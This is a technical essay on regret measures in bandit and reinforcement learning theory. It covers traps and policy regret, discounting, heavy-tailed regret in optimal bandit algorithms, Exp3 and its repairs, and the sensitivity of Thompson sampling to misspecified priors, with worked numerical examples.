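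Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every environment that reacts to its actions. Their proof uses a trap, which can be any action that the learner has some probability p > 0 of choosing first. All losses are 0 in the first round. In every later round, every action has a loss of 1 if the learner started with the trap action, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, and a policy that started with another action would have lost nothing, so policy regret is about pT. External regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in each round.

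External regret stops growing once every action is worthless, so ruin can help an algorithm keep its regret low. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action that causes the environment to assign every action a loss of 1 in the next round. By repeating that action, the algorithm suffers the maximum loss in almost every round, but its regret stays below a constant because the other actions have the same loss in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the environment adapts to the learner.

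Some theorems about Markov decision processes use the same comparison. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) uses a discount factor γ just below 1, so a reward n steps in the future counts γⁿ as much as one now. At every state the learner visits, the paper compares the discounted reward that the best policy could still earn from there with what the learner will earn. Inside a trap the two amounts are equally low, so the difference is zero.

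He and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck, so a regret bound of this kind does not ensure that it has learned a good policy. They consider this a fundamental limitation of online learning in discounted problems. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) also measures regret along the learner's own path.

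The two-button problem without the option to wait shows how large the difference is. Suppose the learner presses the wrong button at its first decision and earns nothing for the rest of a million decisions.

| What the learner is compared with | Regret |
|---|---|
| The best policy, following its own path | 1,000,000 |
| The best action in each round of the learner's path | 1 |
| The best discounted reward still available at each state visited, γ = 0.99 | 100 |

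Auer and colleagues use the comparison in the first row and contrast it with earlier work that followed the learner's path. Their measure would include the full loss from a trap, but they need a finite diameter to prove a bound on that measure.

For environments that react to the learner, Arora and colleagues recover a sublinear bound on policy regret by assuming limited memory. If the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the previous m, the effect of any choice on later losses disappears after m rounds. Their method repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m, and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Only the first m rounds of each batch can still reflect the previous action. If the ordinary algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

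τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

If R(J) = 2√J and there are a million rounds, the bound with the best batch length for each m is about 65,000 for m = 10 and about 310,000 for m = 1,000. At m = 100,000 it exceeds a million, so it guarantees nothing. Limited memory here and finite diameter in the UCRL2 theorem both limit how long a mistake can matter, and both bounds get worse as that time grows.

### Discounting

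Even when the comparison policy follows its own path, the scale of the score can make a long disaster look negligible. Kosoy multiplies the discounted total reward by 1 − γ, so that a learner earning 1 at every step scores 1 and regret lies between 0 and 1. This makes results with different discount factors comparable. She counts learning as successful if this normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1, that is, as the learner plans over longer and longer periods.

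Suppose that γ = 1 − 10⁻⁶ and that a disaster reduces the reward from 1 to 0 for the first 1,000 steps, after which everything returns to normal. The cost is

(1 − γ)·(1 + γ + … + γ⁹⁹⁹) = 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

Losing 0.001 of reward at every step forever adds as much regret as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing all reward permanently from the first step. As γ approaches 1, the regret from any disaster of fixed length goes to zero. In Kosoy's general version of this calculation, a non-fatal error adds at most about (1 − γ) times a quantity that reflects how hard it is to recover.

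Permanent ruin adds much more to regret if it comes early. When the best policy earns 1 at every step and a trap pays 0, entering the trap at step n adds γⁿ to normalised regret. That is about 0.37 at the millionth step, but only about 0.00005 at the ten-millionth. A normalised regret of 0.002 would therefore limit the chance of entering the trap during the first million steps to 0.002/0.37, or about 0.5%. The same regret would allow two separate disasters of 1,000 steps each in every run.

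## Expected regret, high-probability regret and rare bad runs

Expected regret is an average over runs, so a learner can keep it low and still fail completely in a few runs. Suppose a learner makes a million decisions with losses between 0 and 1. In 99.9% of runs it chooses perfectly, and in the other 0.1% it fails at every step. Its expected regret is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which is half the running bound of 2,000.

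A second learner that fails exactly 1,000 times in every run has the same expected regret. If each failure loses an advertiser one click, a company that runs thousands of these learners has little reason to prefer either. A hospital that will run only one has reason to prefer the second, because the first has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving a million patients the wrong treatment.

Real algorithms have a milder form of this problem, and some of those with the lowest possible expected regret cannot avoid it.

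### Why the best algorithms on average have very bad runs

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2023) studies algorithms that, on average, try each worse action no more often than the Lai–Robbins minimum of about ln T/KL. Examples include KL-UCB, a refinement of UCB1, and Thompson sampling, which plays each action with its current probability of being the best.

Let N be the number of times the algorithm plays the second-best action. For normally distributed rewards and many other kinds, Fan and Glynn prove that

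ln P(N > x)/ln x → −1 as T → ∞

for all x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, where γ is any fixed number between 0 and 1. P(N > x) is therefore roughly 1/x. Each play adds the same gap to the regret R, so P(R > x) also falls roughly like 1/x, up to a constant times T. The result holds on a logarithmic scale, which means that the true probability can differ from 1/x by a constant factor or a power of ln T.

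The expected regret of these algorithms is of order ln T, so by Markov's inequality P(R > x) is at most about (ln T)/x. The theorem shows that the actual probability comes close to this limit.

Typical runs don't show how likely a very bad run is. If two actions have normal rewards with variance 1 and a gap of 0.1, a formula that Fan and Glynn quote from their earlier work puts the regret of a typical run of a million rounds at about 276, with a standard deviation of 105. A regret of 10,000 is more than 90 standard deviations away, so on a bell curve it would practically never happen. But it requires 100,000 plays of the worse action, and with a 1/x tail the chance of that is roughly one in 100,000.

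The bad runs begin when the best action does badly by chance. KL-UCB calculates an upper limit on each action's average reward, the highest value that is still plausible given the results so far, and plays the action with the highest limit. If an action has failed N times and never succeeded, its limit in round t is 1 − t^(−1/N).

Suppose again that two treatments cure 70% and 60% of patients, and that the first patients to receive the better treatment all fail to recover. The algorithm switches to the other treatment and soon estimates its cure rate at about 60%. After N failures, it retries the better treatment only when that treatment's limit rises above 0.6, at about patient 2.5^N. After 14 failures, the next trial comes at about patient 373,000. If that patient also fails to recover, the next trial comes at about patient 931,000. By then the algorithm has given the worse treatment to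 nearly everyone, and about 93,000 fewer patients have recovered than if all had received the better one.

The probability of fifteen failures in a row is 0.3^15, or about one in 70 million. In a run 2.5 times as long, one more failure is enough to keep the algorithm on the wrong treatment, and that multiplies the probability by 0.3. The probability of a bad run therefore falls like a power of T rather than exponentially.

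The opposite mistake, in which the worse treatment looks better than it is for a whole run, is much less likely, because that treatment would have to keep outperforming its true cure rate over hundreds of thousands of patients. Fan and Glynn prove that even in runs with very large regret, the observed averages of the worse actions are close to their true values, while the algorithm's estimate of the best action is wrong because it has almost stopped trying that action.

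### Which rewards produce the heaviest tails

In the treatment example, the exponent is 1.31 instead of 1, so the tail is lighter than 1/x. Fan and Glynn obtain the general exponent by imagining a second bandit in which the best action really is bad, with an average of z. There, an optimal algorithm soon neglects it, after about ln T/KL(z, second) trials. The true best action can produce the same poor results by chance, with a probability of about e^(−KL(z, best)) per trial. Multiplying over the trials gives

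P(N > cT) ≈ T^(−KL(z, best)/KL(z, second)),

where c is any fixed fraction below 1. The exponent that matters is the smallest value of this ratio over all z below the second-best average.

With normal rewards, z can be arbitrarily low, and the ratio approaches 1 as z falls, because a few extremely low rewards are about equally surprising from either action. Fan and Glynn call this property "discrimination equivalence". It also holds for most continuous distributions whose extreme low values are rare enough. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the worst result an action can produce is a string of zeros, so the ratio stays above 1.

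| Two actions' rewards | Tail exponent for KL-UCB | Rough chance of more than 100,000 plays of the worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variance | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Success rates of 61% and 60% | 1.03 | 1 in 140,000 |
| Success rates of 70% and 60% | 1.31 | 1 in 4 million |
| Success rates of 99% and 60% | 5.03 | 1 in 10^25 |

The probabilities ignore constant factors, but the exponents fit even fairly short runs. In a simulation with success rates of 50% and 40% and only 5,000 rounds, Fan and Glynn found a tail exponent close to the predicted 1.36. The table also shows that the exponent approaches 1 when two actions are nearly equal, although each wrong choice then adds less regret.

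In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to rewards whose distribution has no known formula. They show that two commonly studied classes lack discrimination equivalence. One contains all distributions of rewards that stay between two fixed limits, and the other contains distributions whose extreme values are limited only on average. In one of their examples, the best action always gives a reward of exactly 1, so an unlucky start can't lead a learner to undervalue it.

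Panda and Agrawal also prove upper bounds on the regret tail for a generalised form of KL-UCB. If rewards can take only finitely many values, their upper bound matches Fan and Glynn's lower bound. A user who rates outcomes on a five-point scale, for example, could therefore calculate the tail exponent before deployment for any assumed pair of reward distributions.

### The price of fewer bad runs

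More exploration makes bad runs rarer. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB to require 1 + b times as much evidence before it neglects an action, which raises the tail exponent by the same factor. With b = 1, the losing streak in the treatment example has to last 30 patients instead of 15, and its probability drops from one in 70 million to about one in 5 quadrillion.

Fan and Glynn prove that if the chance of regret proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^−(1+b) on every bandit in a class, any algorithm must try each worse action at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins formula gives. For the two treatments, that formula puts about 612 patients in a million on the worse treatment. With b = 1, the number rises to about 1,224, and 61 fewer patients recover on average.

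The extra exploration isn't worthwhile if only the average number of recoveries matters, because a one-in-70-million chance of losing 93,000 recoveries lowers the average by only about 0.001. It makes sense when a very bad run matters more than its effect on the average, or when the algorithm's assumptions about the rewards may be wrong, since wrong assumptions make very bad runs even more likely.

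A larger sacrifice makes bad runs exponentially rare. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider learners with two limits on expected regret. It grows no faster than T^α in the worst case and no faster than T^β on any fixed bandit, ignoring logarithms. On a fixed bandit, the chance of a large regret can then fall no faster than about

exp(−C·T^β),

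where C is a constant that depends on the bandit. They also design an algorithm that reaches this rate when it knows T in advance.

UCB1 and Successive Elimination have β = 0, so T^β is 1 and the formula gives no exponential decline in the chance of a large regret. With β = 1/2 and a million rounds, T^β is 1,000, and that chance is around e^−1000 if C is 1. Worst-case expected regret can still grow at the rate √T, so a designer who cares only about that measure loses almost nothing.

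The drawback is higher regret on easy problems, where it now grows like √T instead of ln T. Over a million rounds, that is 1,000 instead of 14, ignoring constants. The algorithm is a version of Successive Elimination with much wider confidence intervals, so it would take a far longer streak of bad luck to drop the best action. The wider intervals also keep poor actions in use for longer. If each trial of a poor action harms a patient, the hospital accepts more harm in every run to avoid a rare run with enormous harm.

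Knowing the length of the run also helps. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that without this knowledge the exponent T^β becomes x^β, where x is the regret in question. With β = 1/2 and a million rounds, the exponent for a regret above 10,000 is then 100 instead of 1,000. A learner that might have to stop at any time must keep its regret low from the beginning, so it can't explore as much early on as a long run would justify.

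### Exp3 and its repairs

In the cases above, very bad runs became rarer as T grew, but with the algorithm Exp3 they need not. Exp3 is designed for adversarial bandits, where an opponent can set every loss in advance, instead of the losses coming from stable distributions. Regret here compares the learner with the single action that does best on those losses.

Exp3 chooses actions at random, favoring those with lower estimated total losses. It observes the loss only for the action it plays, so it divides that loss by the probability with which it chose the action. If an action has a loss of 0.5 and the algorithm plays it with probability 0.01, the estimate is 50 in rounds when it plays the action and 0 in all others. The estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be very large when the probability is small.

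Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that Exp3's expected regret over T rounds with K actions is at most √(2·T·K·ln K), which is close to the best possible order. For two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,665. In a draft of their textbook, they also state that for long enough runs there is a bandit on which Exp3's realised regret is at least T/4 with probability greater than 1/131. The final formula in their proof outline gives a larger probability, about 1/65.

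Lattimore and Szepesvári's bandit has two actions. The first has a loss of 0 in the first half of the run and 1 in the second half. The second has a constant loss between 0.25 and 0.5 in the first half and 0 afterwards. Exp3 learns to prefer the first action early on, and they choose the constant so that the probability of playing the second action can fall to exactly 1/(8T).

With T equal to a million, that is one in 8 million. If Exp3 plays the second action at that point, it divides a loss of at least 0.25 by this probability and adds at least 2 million to the action's estimated total loss. In the second half of the run, the first action loses 500,000, which is too little for its estimated total to catch up, so Exp3 almost certainly stays with the first action to the end and loses a point in every round. The second action would have lost at most 250,000 over the whole run, so the regret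 is at least 250,000.

In at least half of runs, the chance of playing the second action has fallen to this level by the end of the first quarter. In those runs, the fatal play has about a 1-in-32 chance of happening in the second quarter, which gives the overall probability of 1/65.

A regret of 250,000 in one run out of 131 would by itself add about 1,900 to expected regret, more than the limit of 1,665. The bound still holds because realised regret can be negative. In an ordinary run, Exp3 switches to the second action soon after the halfway point and loses much less than it would have by playing either action throughout. These large negative regrets offset the rare large positive ones in the average. Markov's inequality requires a nonnegative quantity, so it can't turn Exp3's expected-regret bound into a limit on bad runs.

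Exp3.P fixes the problem by making some choices uniformly at random, so that no probability becomes too small, and by adjusting the loss estimates. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, objects that this kind of fix forces the learner to choose uniformly at random at least on the order of √T times, which can hurt performance if many actions are poor. Exp3-IX (IX stands for "implicit exploration") instead divides the loss by the probability plus a small constant. If the constant is 0.001, no single loss estimate can exceed 1,000, compared with the 2 million in the example. The estimates become slightly too low on average, which makes rarely tried actions look a little better than they are.

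Both repairs give high-probability bounds of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For long runs, these bounds rule out losing a quarter of all rounds in one run out of 131. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove lower bounds showing that the known high-probability bounds for adversarial bandits are close to the best possible.

### What a high-probability bound leaves open

A high-probability bound has the form

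P(regret ≤ f) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f usually depends on T and δ. It has an advantage over a bound on expected regret when a catastrophe is very costly. If every run with a catastrophe has a regret above f, all such runs belong to the failing fraction, and the chance of a catastrophe is at most δ. Suppose that regret is at most 2,000 in 99.9% of runs. The chance of entering the trap from the earlier example in the first half of a run would then be at most 0.1%, compared with the 0.4% that followed from an expected regret of 2,000. As before, a learner needs help or prior knowledge to guarantee such a bound.

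A high-probability bound doesn't limit how much the learner loses in the runs where the bound fails. The learner at the start of this section, which fails at every step in 0.1% of runs, satisfies a bound with f = 0 and δ = 0.001 whether it loses ten points or a million in those runs.

Runs that exceed the bound can still account for much of the expected regret. If losses are between 0 and 1, a regret bound of f that holds with probability 1 − δ implies only that expected regret over T decisions is at most f + δT. For f = 2,000, δ = 0.001 and a million decisions, this limit is 3,000, of which 1,000 allows for runs that exceed the bound. That term can be much smaller if the same algorithm satisfies a bound for every δ at once. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) describes how to bound expected regret for algorithms of the Exp3 type by integrating such a bound over δ.

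Often the user has to choose δ before the run, because the algorithm, like UCRL2, uses it to set the width of its confidence intervals. A proof for UCRL2 with δ = 0.001 does not show how often the same learner would exceed a looser bound.

Making δ much smaller can raise a regret bound only slightly. UCRL2's bound contains the factor √(log(T/δ)), so reducing δ from one in 1,000 to one in a million raises the bound by only about 15% over a million decisions. Without extra exploration, this is not true of the algorithms that Fan and Glynn study. With a regret tail of 1/x, making the failing fraction 1,000 times smaller requires a regret limit about 1,000 times larger. A δ of one in a million also gives little assurance if there is a one in 100 chance that the theorem's assumptions are false.

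Even in runs where the bound holds, it limits only total regret, so a smaller δ does not rule out a catastrophe that adds at most 1 point to that total.

Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, object that an ordinary high-probability bound describes the regret distribution at a single point. They instead bound P(regret ≥ x) for a range of x in episodic Markov decision processes. Their algorithm modifies the one by Azar and colleagues, using exploration bonuses that grow as a power of the number of episodes instead of its logarithm.

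For the version that knows the number of episodes M in advance, their limit has two parts. The first covers ordinary variation between runs and falls like a bell curve once x is well above a baseline m. The second covers the rare event that the learner's estimates of the environment are badly wrong, after which it may prefer poor actions for a long time. With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the second part is

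S·A·H·M·exp(−2μ·M^α),

where μ and α are settings that control exploration. A larger α makes these errors rarer but raises the baseline,

m = 128·H³·S·A·(0.5·S·ln 2 + μ·M^α)/gap,

where the gap is the smallest amount by which any non-optimal action lowers the expected reward of the episode.

The baseline is about 64 billion for ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode, a million episodes, μ = 1, α = 1/2 and a gap of 0.1. The learner can't lose more than 10 million points in such a run, so the limit gives no information. The baseline drops below the largest possible loss only after about 40 trillion episodes. Khodadadian and Moharrami describe their result as the first of its kind for standard optimistic algorithms in this setting, and later proofs may reduce the constants. For now, the result shows how the tail depends on exploration but can't be used to certify a system of realistic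 size.

### Many deployments

A small δ for one run can become a large probability across many. If 1,000 deployments are independent and each fails with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

With 10,000 deployments, at least one failure is almost certain. Keeping the chance of any failure among 1,000 independent deployments at 1% would require a δ of about one in 100,000 for each.

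Copies of one model don't fail independently. They have the same parameters, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. If δ measures bad luck in training, all the copies share the result of a single draw, because they come from the same training run and the same data. In the extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 copies fail and a 99.9% chance that none do.

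The expected number of failing copies is 1 in both cases. An operator who can repair or replace single failures may prefer independent failures, even though they make at least one failure much more likely. An operator who doesn't know how the failures are related can conclude only that the chance of at least one is no more than 1,000δ, which is 1 here and therefore uninformative.

In the two-treatment example, the dependence can arise from copying a trained learner. If 1,000 hospitals each train their own learner on their own patients, an unlucky series of 15 failures at one hospital doesn't affect the others. But if that series happens at a single hospital whose learner the others copy, they also copy its mistaken estimate of the better treatment. Each copy may later correct the mistake from its own patients' results, but all of them start with the wrong treatment at the same time.

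## Bayesian regret when the prior is wrong

A hospital treats one population of patients, but a bound on Bayesian regret limits only the average regret over all the populations the prior allows. That average can be small even if the learner does very badly with the hospital's actual patients. This is easy to overlook with Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm whose best-known guarantee holds for every prior.

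### A guarantee for every prior

Thompson sampling starts from a prior that gives each possible environment a probability. Before each decision, the learner draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and plays the action that would be best in that environment. After observing the reward, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each environment's probability by the probability of that reward in that environment, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The next draw uses these updated probabilities, known as the posterior.

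Suppose a standard treatment cures 50% of patients. A new treatment cures 85% in world A and 15% in world B, and the prior gives each world a probability of 0.5. The first patient has an even chance of receiving the new treatment. If that patient receives it and recovers, the probability of world A rises to 0.85, and so does the next patient's chance of receiving the new treatment. Results from the standard treatment don't change these probabilities, because its cure rate is the same in both worlds.

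Bubeck and Liu (2013) quote a theorem by Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*. For any prior over bandits with K actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling over n rounds is at most 5√(nK log n). Bubeck and Liu improve this bound to 14√(nK), which is about 19,800 for two actions and a million rounds.

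Both theorems use the same prior to run the algorithm and to average its regret, so "for any prior" does not mean that a bad prior does no harm. If the prior gives an environment very little probability, the learner rarely acts as if that environment were real, and its regret there barely affects the average. In the extreme case, the prior puts all its probability on one environment. The learner then always plays that environment's best action, and its Bayesian regret is zero, however much it would lose in any other environment.

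In the treatment example, suppose that the prior gives world A a probability of only one in a million. Each patient then has a one-in-a-million chance of receiving the new treatment, and this chance stays the same until somebody receives it. With a million patients, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. In world A, such a run loses 350,000 recoveries, so the expected regret there is at least 129,000. In world B, the learner gives the new treatment to at most one patient on average, for an expected regret of no more than 0.35. The Bayesian regret is therefore at most

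0.999999 × 0.35 + 0.000001 × 350,000 ≈ 0.7.

A hospital in world A that relied on this figure would expect to lose less than one recovery.

Bayesian regret has a direct practical meaning when the prior matches real frequencies. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) considers a news site that has to learn which new articles attract readers. If the site faces this task many times, and the appeal of the articles varies as the prior describes, its average regret per task approaches the Bayesian regret. A system that will operate in only one environment has no series of tasks over which its losses could average out.

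### From the average to one environment

A bound on Bayesian regret does imply something about a single environment, as long as the prior gives that environment a positive probability p. Bayesian regret is a weighted sum in which no term is negative, so the true environment's term cannot exceed the total:

p × (regret in the true environment) ≤ Bayesian regret.

Dividing by p gives

regret in the true environment ≤ (Bayesian regret)/p.

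This holds for any learner. With a Bayesian regret of 2,000 over a million decisions and losses between 0 and 1, it gives the following limits.

| Prior probability of the true environment | Bound on regret there |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 200,000 |
| 0.002 | 1,000,000 (no information) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,000,000,000 (no information) |

Dividing by the prior probability weakens any safety guarantee that depends on regret. An expected regret of 2,000 in the true environment limited the chance of entering a trap in the first half of the run to 0.4%. If 2,000 is instead the Bayesian regret and the true environment has a prior probability of 0.01, the expected regret there could be as high as 200,000, which raises the limit to 200,000/500,000, or 40%. At a prior probability of 0.004, the limit reaches 100%.

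Under a continuous prior, Bayesian regret doesn't limit the regret in any single environment. If the prior on the new treatment's cure rate is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the rate is exactly 0.7 is zero, so dividing the Bayesian regret by that probability gives no bound. A learner could fail completely at that one cure rate without changing its Bayesian regret.

A usable bound needs some reason to think the learner does about equally well in similar environments. Suppose someone could prove that its regret at every cure rate from 0.69 to 0.71 is at least half its regret at 0.7. That interval has a prior probability of 0.02, so the regret at 0.7 is at most 2 × 2,000/0.02 = 200,000. With two unknown cure rates, the corresponding square has a prior probability of only 0.0004, and the bound rises to 10 million, which is more than the largest possible regret. Liu and Li (2015),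 in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, note that if a set of environments is too large to list and similar environments need not have similar rewards, Thompson sampling has linear worst-case regret in most of them.

### How much a wrong prior can cost

The division by p applies to any learner, so it could be too pessimistic about Thompson sampling. Liu and Li find the exact rate in a setting with two actions, two possible environments and rewards between 0 and 1. If the prior gives the true environment probability p, the worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1−p)T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million decisions is 100 for p = 0.99 and 10,000 for p = 0.01. For p = 10⁻⁶ the regret is a million, the largest possible.

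Their upper bounds assume that no single reward is more than s times as likely in one environment as in the other, and they grow with s. The lower bounds don't need this assumption, but the one for a poor prior requires a horizon of at least 1/p. With a million decisions and p = 10⁻⁶, the pair of environments in its proof is almost the same as the treatment example. The formula then gives a lower bound on regret of only about 4,200, because its constant is small, while the direct calculation above gives at least 129,000.

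The rate √(T/p) is smaller than the √T/p obtained by dividing a Bayesian regret of order √T by p. This is because a lopsided prior also lowers the Bayesian regret, as it did in the treatment example. Liu and Li show that dividing a bound that accounts for this by p gives their rates, up to logarithmic factors. They find the same dependence on p, again up to logarithmic factors, for EXP4, an algorithm for adversarial bandits that can use a prior as its starting weights. Changing the algorithm may therefore not remove the sensitivity to the prior.

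Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, allow any number of actions and any pair of priors. They compare Thompson sampling using a wrong prior with Thompson sampling using the right one, and average both scores over environments drawn from the right prior. The wrong prior lowers the expected score by at most

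2·H²·TV·B,

where H is the horizon and B is the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards. TV is the total variation distance between the priors, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of environments. A prior that leaves out a possibility with a true probability of one in 1,000 is therefore at a distance of at least 0.001 from the right prior.

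The horizon H appears squared because it is a factor in both the probability that the two versions of the learner diverge and the loss if they do. At each step, they choose differently with probability at most 2·TV on average, so the probability that they ever diverge is at most 2·H·TV. Once they diverge, they see different data, and the loss can be as large as H·B.

With B = 1 and a distance of 0.001, the bound is 0.2 points for a run of ten decisions, which is reassuring. For 1,000 decisions it is 2,000 points, twice the most any learner can lose. For a million decisions, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.0000005.

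Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for the worst pairs of priors their bound is the best possible up to a constant. An artificial example shows how a small error in the prior can do great damage. Suppose that exactly one of a million drugs cures an illness and that a doctor has 1,000 patients. A further drug, X, almost never works, but a patient's reaction to it reveals which of the other drugs does. The right prior gives X a 0.001 chance of being the cure, so Thompson sampling tries it on each patient with that probability. After one trial of X, every later patient gets the right drug, and about 368 of the 1,000 recover on average. A wrong prior that gives X no chance of being the cure differs from the right one by only 0.001, but with it Thompson sampling never tries X, and on average fewer than one patient recovers.

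The error adds so much regret because it changes which data the learner collects. In passive learning, where data arrive whatever the learner does, an inaccurate prior usually matters less as the data accumulate. But Cai and colleagues point out that when a learner rules out an action because of its prior, it gets no data from that action that could correct the prior.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that stays informative over long runs. They measure the error by D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the wrong one for each action's quality. If the qualities of the K actions are independent, average regret per decision is at most

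√(K·ln K/(2T)) + √(K·D/2).

With two actions, a million decisions and D = 0.001, the first term is about 830 points over the whole run and the second is about 31,600. The second term does not shrink per decision as the horizon grows, and Cai and colleagues give an example where regret per decision stays constant. The bound also fails when the wrong prior rules out something the true prior allows, because D is then infinite. Like the bound by Simchowitz and colleagues, it limits regret averaged over the true prior, so regret can still be much higher in a rare environment.

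### Wrong assumptions about the rewards

If the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses, p is zero and dividing by p gives no bound. Theorems about Bayesian learners usually exclude this case by assuming realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Kosoy tries to avoid this assumption with infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which specify only part of an environment.

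The assumption can fail even when the family of distributions is correct, if one parameter is wrong. Fan and Glynn study KL-UCB in two-action bandits with normally distributed rewards whose variance differs from the one the algorithm assumes. If the actual variance is v times the assumed one, the probability that the algorithm plays the worse action more than x times falls roughly like x^(−1/v). For v above 1, the expected number of such plays grows at least about as fast as T^(1−1/v), instead of ln T.

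| Actual variance divided by assumed variance | Growth of expected plays of the worse action | Value at a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln T | 14 |
| 1.1 | at least about T^0.09 | 3.5 |
| 2 | at least about T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 4 | at least about T^0.75 | 32,000 |
| 10 | at least about T^0.9 | 250,000 |

Underestimating the variance makes the learner too confident in small samples, so an unlucky start is more likely to make it neglect the best action. Expected regret approaches linear growth as v rises. A 10% error also makes regret eventually grow faster than logarithmically, but the table gives no reason to expect much additional regret within a million rounds. Fan and Glynn add that the result holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors, and that rewards correlated over time cause similar problems.

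A designer who suspects such an error can assume a larger variance than the data suggest. For normal rewards, this is equivalent to the extra exploration that makes very bad runs rarer, and it raises expected regret by the same amount.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies what happens to Thompson sampling with two actions when its model is wrong. In the "self-confirming" case, the rewards from each action support the hypothesis that recommends that action. The learner eventually settles on one of the two, and chance determines which. If it settles on the worse action, its expected loss is the same in every later round, so its regret grows linearly. In the "self-defeating" case, the rewards from each action support the hypothesis that recommends the other one, and the learner never stops switching between them.

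### What diffuse priors can and cannot fix

Users of Thompson sampling often start with a diffuse prior, which spreads probability widely instead of favouring particular environments. In ordinary bandits, this deals well with much of the problem. Liu and Li list worst-case results for Thompson sampling with such priors, and these results are comparable to those for UCB algorithms and match the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

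Those results don't contradict the lower bounds for poor priors. A uniform prior over cure rates gives any exact pair of rates a probability of zero, but it gives each treatment a substantial chance of being the better one. The learner therefore tries both treatments, and what it learns about one changes the probabilities of many similar environments at once. In the example with one-in-a-million odds, by contrast, the prior nearly ruled out the better treatment from the start.

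Simulations suggest that moderate errors in the prior may matter little in practice. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), which covers problems where several players' actions affect the outcome, reports nearly the same regret after changes to the mean and spread of a normal prior. These tests covered reasonable variations in one setting, so they don't address a prior that gives the truth almost no probability.

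Making a prior wider can also be cheap. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its d features and the learner has to find the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its bound on the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling is

d·r·√V + σ·d·√T,

where r limits the size of an action's features, V is the sum of the prior variances of the weights, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With ten features, r = σ = 1 and a million decisions, the second term is 10,000. Raising each weight's prior standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the first term from about 32 to 316, which is still small in comparison.

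The first term is the regret from initial exploration, equal to that of about d very bad choices. In the example, that means ten choices that can each lose about 32 points. This loss is modest if the learner can recover from it. In an environment with a trap, however, a diffuse prior may lead the learner to try every action, including the fatal one, which it could have avoided with an accurate prior.

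Low Bayesian regret also doesn't guarantee low worst-case regret in linear bandits. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) constructs problems on which standard linear Thompson sampling can have linear regret for a time that grows exponentially with the dimension d. Its Bayesian regret is of order d√T up to logarithms. The known worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √d and requires the learner to draw weights from a wider distribution than its posterior. Hamidi and Bayati show that this widening is unavoidable in general, although a modified algorithm needs much less of it under mild conditions.

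Recent papers warn against relying on worst-case results when the prior is informative. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, stress that the standard bounds depend on diffuse priors, which make the learner explore every action enough. Designers often choose Thompson sampling because an informative prior lets them explore less. For example, a news site with thousands of new articles may want to use the headlines to avoid testing most of them. Cai and colleagues point out that if the prior is correct, an action with less than a 1/T chance of being the best gets less than one trial on average over T rounds. This saves much exploration when the headlines are a good guide, but if the model underrates an article because of its headline, the site may never test the article and discover the error.

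The standard results fix the environment and the prior before letting the horizon grow. With a hundred billion patients instead of a million, the learner in the treatment example would usually find the better treatment within the first few million. But if the horizon is fixed first, some prior gives the true environment so little probability that the learner probably won't discover its mistake in time. Cai and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to conclude from sublinear regret that the data will soon overcome a bad prior.

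### Acting optimally on a prior

An agent is Bayes-optimal if no policy has a higher expected total reward under its prior. Since the comparison policy's score doesn't depend on what the agent does, this is the same as having the lowest possible Bayesian regret. Bubeck and Liu describe finding such a policy as a purely computational problem. John Gittins found a practical solution in 1979 for bandits whose actions are independent under the prior, but the computation seems hopeless in general without that independence. Thompson sampling is much easier to run and has low Bayesian regret in bandits, though it usually isn't Bayes-optimal.

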